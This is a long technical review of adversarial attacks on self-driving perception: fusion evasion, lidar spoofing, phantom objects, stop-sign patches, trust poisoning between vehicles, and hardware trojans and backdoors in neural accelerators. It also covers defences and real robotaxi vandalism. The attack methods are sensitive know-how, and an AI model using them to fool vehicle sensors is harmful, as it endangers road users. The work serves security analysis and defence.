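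The lidar software made this search difficult because its neural network receives only summary figures for each grid cell. Moving a point sideways changes nothing until it crosses into the next cell, when the figures for both cells jump. Optimisers that rely on gradual improvement don't work with these jumps, so Cao and colleagues replaced them with a smooth approximation. Their method then hid the cone in all 100 recorded scenes. A search method that doesn't need gradual changes succeeded in 9% of scenes, even with twice as many attempts, and random changes of a similar size succeeded in 8%.

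Cao and colleagues attacked detectors from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use late fusion with fixed merging rules. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the object, so no merging rule could have recovered it. The table shows how well the attacks worked as the tests became more physical.

| Test | Sensors | Normal object | Altered object |
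|---|---|---|---|
| Cone added to 100 recorded scenes | Camera and lidar | Detected in all | Missed in all |
| Full-size printed cube on a road | Lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone at 15% scale | Camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Simulated camera and lidar | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

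No physical test used a full-size object with both sensors. The full-size cube was tested against an older lidar detector, without a camera. The small cone was photographed with a phone from a position equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres from a real cone, too close for a car at normal speed to stop. Evidence that the attack works from farther away comes from digital tests, in which it succeeded more than 95% of the time at 5 to 35 metres.

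An attacker may not need the exact detectors used in the target vehicle. Cao and colleagues also altered a toy car to fool one pair of camera and lidar detectors and tested it on other pairs, where it succeeded about 75% of the time on average. But many of those pairs shared a detector with the original, which probably made the transfer easier. The researchers did not test early fusion or neural networks that merge the sensors' detections.

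Smoothing the input data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. Retraining one of the camera detectors on altered objects reduced the rate to 69%. Grouping the lidar points without classifying them should work better, as with the rooftop objects that hide a car from lidar.

Adding radar does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2024 Yi Zhu and colleagues used a single type of object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. Khan and colleagues explain that such attacks use reflective material, such as metal foil, to deceive the radar. In tests on a real automated vehicle, two small objects kept another vehicle hidden from the system. An attacker generally needs access to the target's detectors, or good substitutes, to design such an object, but needs no transmitter or synchronisation to use it.

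### False points behind a real car

After showing that fusion rejects simple phantoms, Hallyburton and colleagues designed one that it accepts. Because a single camera shows a car's direction but not its distance, the car's bounding box in the image corresponds to a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region of space that extends away from the camera. The frustum attack places false lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind the real car, so that they line up with the car in the image and appear consistent with the camera data.

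One of the tested networks, Frustum PointNet, uses the image to find a car and then searches the lidar points in the car's frustum to locate it. In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 real lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, and the network placed the car at the false points. Because the network relied on lidar for distance, corrupting the lidar data was enough to change the reported position of a car that the camera had correctly detected. A vehicle relying on the false position could brake too late.

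The attack is black-box. The attacker needs to know roughly where the target car is but nothing about the networks. Points scattered at random within a small cluster worked about as well as points copied from a real car, so the attacker does not need to reproduce a car's outline.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which combined camera and lidar. They varied the number of points and their distance from the target. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination created a phantom. At 35 metres, at least one combination made the real car disappear in about half of cases for every detector except EPNet.

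These figures are much higher than the success rate an attacker could expect from one attempt. If an attack had an independent 5% chance of working at each of 50 placements, at least one placement would work for 92% of cars, but an attacker on the road would not know which one.

The researchers also tested the spoofing with real hardware. From behind a parked car, they moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther away, then repeated the test with the target car moving. The attack laser and the victim's lidar stayed still in the second test, so the full attack has not been demonstrated in moving traffic. The tests used a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar. A lidar with random pulse timing would probably scatter the cluster.

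### Attacking a fusion network through its camera

Designers often treat the camera as less important than lidar for locating objects in three dimensions, since lidar measures distance directly. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), by Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues, tested whether attacking the camera alone could defeat camera-lidar fusion. They used white-box access to the fusion networks to optimise printed patches. For networks that respond mainly to changes on an object itself, they attached the patch to the target vehicle.

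The attack affected all six fusion networks tested. In one result, a target object's detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, so a vehicle with a detection threshold of 0.3 would have missed the object, although the lidar still measured its shape correctly. In another, mean average precision (average precision averaged over the object classes) fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

Giving the camera less weight than lidar limits the effect of an ordinary camera failure much more than the effect of a deliberate attack. Suppose a network gives lidar evidence a weight of 0.7 and camera evidence a weight of 0.3. If both values are 0.9, the combined score is 0.9. If the camera found nothing and contributed zero, the score would still be 0.63. But an adversarial patch can push the camera's value below zero, and a value of −1.5 would lower the score to 0.18.

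Late fusion would resist this attack better, because a separate lidar detector would still report the vehicle. Whether the car would then brake depends on how the system merges conflicting camera and lidar results.

### The simulated phantom pedestrian

Khan and colleagues proposed a phantom attack that corrupts both sensors. An infrared laser would produce a pedestrian-like pattern in the camera image while another signal would create lidar points in the same place. The attacker would need to know roughly how the two sensors are aligned and coordinate the signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. In 50 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.7 metres, more than the width of a pedestrian.

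Khan and colleagues simulated the sensor outputs without attack hardware. They pasted photographs of real pedestrians into scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and added a cluster of lidar points at the matching position, with the same density and distribution as points from a real pedestrian. The detector gave the phantom pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the scene 0.43. The researchers conclude that a fusion system is likely to accept a phantom when the camera and lidar data agree.

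The detector Khan and colleagues name does not support this conclusion. They describe PointPillars as a fusion model, but *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) presented a network that takes only lidar data and compared it with methods that also use images. Hallyburton and colleagues list it as a lidar detector, as do Khan and colleagues earlier in their own paper. A standard PointPillars network would ignore the pasted photograph and respond only to the added points. The experiment would then show that a lidar detector accepts points arranged like a pedestrian, which is unsurprising and would not be evidence about fusion.

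Khan and colleagues may have added a camera input to the network, but they don't describe doing so. They could have tested whether the photograph mattered by inserting the points without it. If the phantom still scored 0.74, the photograph had no effect.

The phantom's score of 0.74, against 0.43 for the car, is not meaningful evidence that the phantom was more convincing. Khan and colleagues attribute the car's lower score to its distance. The scores may also be on different scales, since Lang and colleagues trained one network for cars and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Khan and colleagues present a single representative scene and give no success rate.

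Pasting in a photograph also skips the hardest part of the attack. The researchers argue that the photograph is equivalent to an infrared projection because both would make the camera's detector report a pedestrian, but nobody has shown that the projection would do so. They acknowledge that automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, that the air blurs a projected pattern over distance, and that a strong laser can saturate the sensor. They claim only that fusion would be vulnerable if an attacker could produce such signals. Testing even this limited claim would require a network that uses both sensors.

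### Checks between sensors

Fusion software can also check explicitly whether the sensors agree. A defence called LIFE compares camera and lidar detections in the front view and matches distinctive points in the image with lidar depths. It also predicts each sensor's next reading from earlier ones. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, LIFE works well against simple phantoms because the camera detects nothing where they appear. They argue that it would not stop the frustum attack, whose points line up with a real car, but they did not test this.

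Raising an alarm every time the sensors disagree would be impractical. If two sensors each miss 10% of objects independently, exactly one of them misses an object in 18% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 9%, while the share of objects that both miss rises from 1% to 5.5%. The check would therefore raise fewer alarms in the more dangerous situation. When Apollo hit the altered cone in simulation, the camera and lidar detectors both missed it in every frame, so they never disagreed.

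Some defences compare lidar detections with the surrounding points instead of the camera image. CARLO, for example, rejects a detected car if too many laser pulses seem to pass through it. A phantom car behind a real one can evade this check because the real car blocks most of the pulses. Hallyburton and colleagues also found that CARLO stopped few ordinary phantoms 30 metres away, where fewer pulses cross the space a car would occupy.

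CARLO can help an attacker hide a real car. False points placed behind the car make it look as if lidar pulses had passed through it, so CARLO deletes the detection. With up to 200 points, this worked on as many as 40% of cars 50 metres away. Another defence, ShadowCatcher, looks for the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in the lidar data. Hallyburton and colleagues found that it performed worse than its developers had reported, and attribute this partly to the original evaluation, which tuned the defence on its test data and gave it the true positions of objects.

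A check on distance would be more useful against the frustum attack. In the earlier example, the false points made a car 25 metres away appear to be 32 metres away. For a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and half a metre between its lenses, the car's disparity should be 20 pixels at the true distance and 15.6 at the false one. A good stereo system could measure that difference. Radar should also detect the car at 25 metres.

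With a single camera, the software would have to judge distance from apparent size. A car 1.8 metres wide looks as wide at 25 metres as a vehicle 2.3 metres wide does at 32. At the false position, the vehicle would therefore seem unusually wide for a car but plausible for a truck. This evidence could justify slowing down, but it would be too weak on its own to justify rejecting the lidar measurement.

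Distance checks cannot detect the altered cone because neither detector reports an object to compare. The vehicle would have to check the raw lidar data for points above the road that don't belong to any detected object. This check would also flag some harmless debris, so its designers would have to choose how large a cluster of such points must be before the car brakes.

### Vehicles that share what they perceive

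Connected vehicles can exchange sensor data or detections, so one car can warn another about a pedestrian hidden behind a van. A compromised vehicle could report false objects over the same connection. Many defences therefore reduce trust in a vehicle whose reports conflict with the majority. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can use this rule to discredit an uncompromised vehicle.

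The TrustFlip attack uses an object that lidar detectors recognise from some directions but not from others. If three cars detect the object and a fourth does not, the defence may treat the fourth car's data as false and ignore it. The attacker doesn't need to compromise any vehicle or send false messages. The attacker needs white-box knowledge of the detectors and the defence to prepare the object, but needs to know only the road layout and the cars' approximate positions to place it.

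In tests on two datasets, the defences flagged or suppressed the targeted vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Average precision fell much less, by at most 6 percentage points, or 13 if the attacker could choose the most critical scenes, probably because other cars often see the same objects as the excluded one. The danger is greatest when only the excluded car can see a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues confirmed the object's lidar behaviour with physical prototypes, but measured the effect on shared perception only in the datasets.

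They also proposed a countermeasure called TrustReflect. Each vehicle runs the consistency check on its own data and marks doubtful areas, which the system then leaves out when it calculates trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the dataset. However, leaving out doubtful areas also removes evidence that could expose a vehicle that is actually sending false data about those areas.

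## When a perception error becomes a crash

If a car's detector misses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, the error usually doesn't change how the car drives. It becomes dangerous when it lasts until the car can no longer respond in time, and few experiments have measured that. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks whose effects had been assessed on the whole vehicle, and kept 21 papers from 9,748 search results. They also filtered by publication venue, so there are probably more such studies, but studies of this kind are a small part of the field.

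### Braking distance and missed frames

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second, towards a van that has stopped in its lane. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 16.67\times0.5 + \frac{16.67^2}{2\times6} \approx 31.5\ \text{metres},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the response time and $a$ the deceleration. An attack that hides the van only beyond 31.5 metres does not stop the car from braking in time. If the van stays hidden until it is 20 metres away, the car still brakes but hits it at about 42 km/h. A car that brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs 49 metres, so the attack can end sooner and still cause a crash.

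Between 100 metres and 31.5 metres, a camera running at 10 frames a second takes about 41 frames. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the van in each frame, and the frames are independent, the probability that the detector misses the van in all 41 is $0.9^{41}$, or about 1.3%. The detector would therefore almost always find the van at least once.

One detection may not be enough, however. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm an object, any given three consecutive frames have only a one in a thousand chance of meeting that requirement. Over the whole approach, there is about a 96.5% chance that the tracker never confirms the van. A rule meant to suppress false objects therefore makes the hiding attack much more effective. The attacker still needs a high success rate, because the chance falls to about 45% if the attack hides the van in 70% of frames, and to less than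 4% at 50%. Phantom attacks can work with a much lower success rate, because a phantom that appears in only half of the 41 frames has a 96% chance of appearing in three in a row.

Real frames are not independent. The next frame shows the van from 1.7 metres closer, in the same light and from nearly the same angle, so a pattern that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. This correlation can help either the attacker or the defender. One attack might hide the van completely on nine approaches out of ten and fail completely on the tenth. Its average success rate is 90%, but the detector misses the van in all 41 frames on 90% of approaches, instead of the 1.3% expected if frames were independent. Another attack might hide the van in 37 frames of every approach and always fail in the same four consecutive frames. Its average is also about 90%, yet the tracker confirms the van every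 time. Predicting a crash therefore requires knowing where the failures occur as well as the average success rate.

### Precision, continuity, closeness and scenario

Zhang and colleagues identify four conditions that determine whether a perception error causes physical harm. One is precision, or how closely the attacker can control the error. Hiding a car from the perception system takes little precision, but shifting its detected position by half a metre in a chosen direction takes a lot. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and ignorance of the target's software all reduce precision. Some published attacks avoid this problem by assuming unrealistic access. One calculates false satellite-navigation signals from the victim's own lidar data, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

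Continuity is how consistently the error persists from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, which fits the braking example. An attack on the prediction module needs high continuity. In one study they cite, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

A false object has to appear near the car's path to cause hard braking, but nearby objects are harder to fake or hide in both camera images and lidar data. Hiding an object is easier in fast traffic, because the car must start braking farther from it. At 30 km/h, the car in the braking example could stop within 10 metres, so the attack would have to keep working until the car was that close.

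The last condition is the scenario, meaning what else is on the road. A car that misses a stop sign hits nobody if the junction is empty. Detecting another vehicle late may be harmless if both are moving at the same speed, but fatal if the other vehicle has stopped. An attacker therefore has to create a dangerous situation or wait for one.

These conditions are qualitative, so they are useful for finding weak assumptions in an attack but do not give the probability of a crash. Two experts mapped the path of errors for each attack and settled their differences by discussion, and 15 other researchers each reviewed one map. Most reviewers considered the maps accurate, but only 53% approved of how the maps represented uncertainty.

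### Errors that later modules remove or enlarge

Engineering choices that weren't made for security can still stop an attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. A published attack places objects around a parked car so that small detection errors make the car seem about to pull out, but Apollo would not predict the parked car's movement. Earlier studies also attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Researchers who treat a few connected neural networks as a driving system can miss these safeguards.

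The same modules can also make a small error worse. Apollo and Autoware track each type of object differently, which creates a weakness. Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" in recorded data from nuScenes. Their tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it discarded the car's track and movement history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system made no prediction for a car that the detector had found in every frame. An attacker would only need to change the label, and that generally takes less precision and continuity than hiding the car.

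In another test, the researchers delayed the lidar data by one second before a network combined it with camera images. The network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, a car travels almost 17 metres in a second, so the lidar data and camera images would show quite different scenes. A third test shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. Zhang and colleagues inserted all these errors directly into the data, so the tests show how errors spread, but not that an attacker could cause them from the roadside.

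### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. The team, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, is separate from the one behind the AdvRoad posters. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, including the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and filmed them from the road, 45 to 4 metres away. They then ran four detectors on the videos to get a detection rate for each stretch of road.

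In a driving simulator, the researchers then randomly deleted the stop sign from the detector's output at the rates they had measured. They passed the remaining output to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard speed and steering controllers. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, with ten runs at each speed. No attack caused the car to run the stop sign, although the attacks succeeded against the detector alone about 45% of the time on average.

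The attacks worked best far from the sign, where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. During one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had confirmed the sign in time for the car to brake.

The highest component-level success rate, 71.2%, was also misleading. It came from an old version of YOLO that could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, but the researchers counted every miss at those distances as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

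Wang and colleagues then designed a stronger attack, SysAdv, which makes two changes to how existing methods optimise a pattern. Earlier attacks had given every apparent size of the sign equal weight. For a camera with focal length $f$, a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has a width in the image of

$$s = \frac{fL}{D}.$$

As a car approaches at constant speed, the sign grows slowly at first and then faster in the camera image, so the number of frames in which it has a given size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. A sign 20 pixels wide takes about four times as many frames to grow by one pixel as a sign 40 pixels wide. SysAdv weights sizes in this proportion and ignores distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector cannot find even a normal sign. This focuses the optimisation on the frames that affect braking.

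The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car failed to stop. FTE is a hiding attack from 2022.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
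| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Against YOLOv5, the component-level success rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, yet at 35 miles an hour the car went from always stopping to never stopping. The 10% result at 25 miles an hour required a further adjustment to the pattern. Both versions of FTE worked better at higher speeds or with gentler braking. When the researchers varied the tracker and brakes, the original attack made the car run the stop sign in an average of 18% of runs, and every success came with braking at 3.4 m/s² rather than 6 m/s². SysAdv succeeded in about 98%, even with a tracker that deleted an object only after 40 consecutive misses. Waiting longer to delete an object doesn't help if the tracker has never confirmed the sign.

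The claim that published attacks have no system-level effect applies only to the stop-sign attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians. The original pattern caused a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. For this test, they added the pattern to videos digitally, which avoids the difficulties of printing it.

All the simulations deleted detections independently from frame to frame. The deletion rates varied with distance, but within each stretch the simulator could not reproduce a real attack pattern that fails several frames in a row. The car also used only a camera to detect signs and pedestrians, and the attackers knew its detector when they designed the patterns.

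### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The Irvine group then tested printed signs on production cars whose software they could not inspect (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They used four models from 2023 and 2024, each from a different major brand. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five sign-recognition functions to attack. For each function, they made six altered signs by combining three published hiding attacks with two publicly available detectors, used as substitutes for the car's own. They tested each combination three times.

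The cars displayed the correct sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving the same car, the altered sign hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. FTE never worked, although its original paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

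This may be partly because cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. These systems kept the sign in memory until the car had passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within seconds.

With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to succeed for the entire approach, while a phantom attack has to succeed only once. If the approach contains $m$ periods long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability $x$, then in simplified form

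$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{phantom}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five periods, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time because it must work in all five, while a phantom sign succeeds 97% of the time because it needs only one. Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to measurements of printed signs. Even with white-box access, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The remaining hiding attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, but a phantom version of it would still succeed an estimated 87.6% of the time.

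Memory cannot explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six altered stop signs, and the car that was fooled by two of them did remember signs. The attacks' poor transfer from the substitute detectors to the cars' own software seems at least as important.

Hiding a sign from the car was also harder in these tests than it would be in normal traffic, because Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 miles an hour, for safety, on the roof of a car park. If a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 13 chances to do so at that speed but only about two at 35 miles an hour. An altered sign that goes undetected in 90% of these one-second periods would then stay hidden for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 miles an hour and 82% of the time at 35.

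The researchers measured which signs appeared on the car's display, not whether the car stopped. This goes beyond measuring a detector's output but does not show a system-level effect on driving. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high because it includes every vehicle with sign recognition sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four.

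### Driving agents that overrule their networks

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a research competition that uses the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The agents are complete programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the attacks did not change their code. In these agents, a neural network predicts commands or a path directly from camera images, so they are closer to end-to-end driving than the modular systems that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

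Road patches designed to stop the car worked against all three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. The researchers had to adjust the patch for the simulator's colours and image quality. Without that adjustment, it did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch of random noise.

Steering attacks failed against TCP and NEAT even when they misled the network. On a straight road, for example, a patch made TCP's network aim to the left, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP compares the predicted path with the next point on its planned route, and if the two differ too much, it steers towards the route point instead. When the researchers disabled this rule, the patch made the car leave its lane. Disabling NEAT's equivalent rule did not make the attack succeed, probably because the controller that converts its path into steering commands absorbed the error. Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's rules make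 a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of the simulated town.

The rule works because the route comes from satellite positioning, not the camera. It offers little protection against an unwanted stop, since standing still is compatible with any route, and it could not prevent a car from hitting a hidden pedestrian on the correct route. Wong and colleagues tested only two locations, and the attacker knew the network's parameters. They also turned off lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier than it would be on a real road.

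Tests on small robots add physical hardware, but the robots move much more slowly than cars. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked single-camera robot cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. False lane lines from a projector strongly affected the robots' steering, but most of the other attacks altered data inside software that the attacker had already compromised. Under the braking assumptions used above, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second stops in 1.3 metres, so a successful attack at that speed is weak evidence about a car that needs 31.5 metres to stop.

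### Overrated attacks or underestimated attackers

The argument that physical attacks are overrated is that they can fool a detector without making the complete vehicle misbehave. Published stop-sign attacks caused no violations in the first simulations, and 28 of 30 combinations failed on commercial cars. Route checks blocked the steering attacks on TCP. Sensor fusion would probably stop more attacks, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested it against only four of 59 attacks on detection or positioning. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a vehicle with several sensors.

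The opposing argument is that these tests mostly measured old attacks, while a real attacker could adapt. The best evidence for this is SysAdv, which turned attacks that had never made the simulated car run a stop sign into attacks that did so in about 70% of runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues left it out of their commercial tests because nobody had shown that it transferred to unfamiliar models. They also used the same altered signs on every car, whereas an attacker could rent the target car model and keep changing a sign until the display failed to show it. The 6.67% success rate understates what such an attacker could achieve. Trying all six stop signs would have defeated one of the two stop-sign functions every time.

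Two other studies used real vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving, and Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The first result concerns sign recognition in a single car from 2019 or earlier, and the second study did not test a commercial vehicle's braking decision.

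There is fairly strong evidence that published hiding patches rarely work on recent cars. We can be less confident about an attacker who prepares for one particular model, because none of the commercial tests tried that. Such preparation would be slow, since the attacker would have to print a sign and drive past it for every attempt, and the display would show only whether it had worked. In these tests, phantom attacks deserve more concern than hiding attacks because they need fewer successful frames, and because both sign memory and the caution built into driving software can make them more effective.

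### Interference on public roads

People have already found easier ways to stop driverless cars. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged the public to disable empty robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). The targets were Waymo and Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The group complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and recorded people without consent (Thubron, *San Francisco protestors are disabling autonomous vehicles using traffic cones*). City officials warned of more congestion because a disabled car needed a technician to reset it. Waymo called the protest vandalism and said the group misunderstood how its vehicles work.

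Placing a cone on the bonnet is deliberate interference, but it does not necessarily cause a perception error. If the sensors detect a real object there and the planner keeps the car stopped, perception has worked correctly. The cone might also block part of a sensor's view, and neither article establishes which stopped the cars. The closest research equivalent is what Zhang and colleagues call a planning attack, in which someone places ordinary objects where they make the software overly cautious.

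In other cases, the car perceived the obstruction correctly. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of an occupied Waymo in San Francisco that January. The car stayed still while he stood close to it, trapping its three passengers for about six minutes. It drove away once he stepped far enough back. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and did not take remote control.

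In Denver, Waymo and the police linked one man to at least 30 egg attacks on the company's cars between September and November 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, he trapped some of the cars by parking in front of them and putting cones around them. Cleaning cost about $2,000, but the district attorney's office declined to bring criminal charges because the cars had no lasting damage.

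A car that pushed past people or cones would be harder to trap and more dangerous to everyone else. The software cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a pedestrian who has stopped in front of the car to look at a phone. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) quotes Waymo describing such confrontations as "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips.

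Some incidents involve only property damage. The San Francisco Standard also reported a lawsuit in which Waymo accused a woman of slashing tyres on 19 of its vehicles. International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 who had climbed onto a Waymo and torn out parts. Such cases are evidence that people are willing to attack robotaxis, but not that they can manipulate the vehicles' perception.

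None of these articles describes an optimised patch, a spoofed lidar signal or a laser aimed at a camera. That is only weak evidence that nobody has used one on a public road, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary malfunction. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation, based on US workplace-safety records, into injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. These false detections led to sprains and whiplash without a collision or any known attacker. To identify a deliberately caused false detection, investigators would need the original sensor recordings and probably evidence from the scene, which an attack with light may not leave.

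## Hardware trojans in perception chips and sensors

A hardware trojan makes the chip itself produce the wrong result, whereas an attack with a sticker or a laser feeds misleading input to a chip that works as designed. Researchers first designed hardware trojans for neural networks in 2018, and nearly all the evidence since then comes from simulations and laboratory boards.

### Trigger and payload

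The trigger is the condition that activates a trojan, and the payload is what the trojan then does. Suppose a circuit calculates a detection score $y$. A simple trojan adds a switch after it:

$$y_{\text{out}} = (1-g)\,y + g\,y_{\text{bad}}.$$

The signal $g$ stays at 0 until the trigger condition occurs. It then changes to 1, and the false score $y_{\text{bad}}$ replaces the correct one. While $g$ is 0, the chip gives the same answers as an unaltered chip and passes ordinary tests.

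A trigger can be a rare data pattern, a physical signal or a count. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a random 1,024-bit input, which would practically never occur by chance. A counter needs no signal from the attacker, but the attacker cannot choose where the car will be when the payload activates. At ten frames a second, a counter set to one million would activate it after about 28 hours of driving.

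### Where someone could alter a circuit

Few companies make a complete chip themselves. A chip designer typically licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry, uses other companies' software to turn the design into a layout, and sends the layout to an outside factory, called a foundry. Other companies then package the chip and mount it on a circuit board.

A malicious supplier of licensed blocks can include a trojan in them, leaving the buyer no clean version for comparison. A compromised design tool can add one while translating a clean design. According to Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a single person with access to the layout files, at the foundry or on the way to it, could insert a trojan because some harmful changes require no unusual manufacturing step. During assembly or repair, someone could replace a component or add a small circuit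 to the board.

People at these stages usually don't know which neural network the chip will run. Carmakers may train the network after the chip is made, and they update it in cars on the road.

### The first designs for neural networks

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) considers a chip whose circuits permanently contain one trained network. The attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, but not the data its developers used to train and test it.

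The attacker first chooses an image as the trigger and calculates the values $H_l$ that one layer of the network, layer $l$, produces for it. The attacker then looks for a change $p$ to as few of these values as possible such that

$$F_{l+1:L}(H_l + p) \neq F_{l+1:L}(H_l),$$

where $F_{l+1:L}$ is the rest of the network. This is the same kind of search that produces an adversarial example, but it changes the outputs of neurons inside the network instead of pixels. The trojan's trigger circuit recognises the values that the chosen image sends into layer $l$, and its payload adds $p$.

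In a classifier of handwritten digits, changing 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two of 5,880, was enough to cause a wrong answer. The paper's summary gives this figure for an attack that forces a particular digit, but the detailed results give 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, for that harder task. Neither attack changed the network's answers on ordinary test images.

Clements and Lao simulated the attack only in software, so their experiments show how few neurons an attacker needs to change, but not how reliably a real circuit would recognise the trigger. A camera never records the same image twice, so a trojan in a car would have to respond to a range of similar values, which increases the risk of accidental activation. The attack would also fail if the carmaker replaced the network.

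### A dormant trojan in a commercial accelerator

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a hardware trojan that can be built before the attacker has the model it will target. The researchers added it to a commercial Xilinx accelerator, a circuit design specialised for neural-network arithmetic. The trojan is inactive when it leaves the factory. After obtaining the model from a car, the attacker calculates a few replacement parameters and loads them into the trojan, for example during a workshop visit.

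An accelerator has too little memory to hold a whole network, so it loads the parameters in portions from the computer's main memory. The trojan is in the loading circuit, where it checks the address of each portion against a short list and, when an address matches, substitutes its own parameters before the calculation starts. The accelerator then runs a network with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Here the network classifies a stop sign as "right of way" when the sign has a small square pattern on it.

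Since the trojan can store only a few parameters, the researchers looked for the smallest change $\delta$ to the network's parameters $\theta$ that would create the backdoor:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_0 \quad\text{such that}\quad f_{\theta+\delta}(x)=\text{stop},\quad f_{\theta+\delta}(x+T)=\text{right of way}.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of parameters that change, $x$ is an image of a stop sign and $T$ is the trigger pattern. The pattern was designed to excite one neuron near the end of the network as strongly as possible, so altering a few connections in the final layer was enough to change the network's answer.

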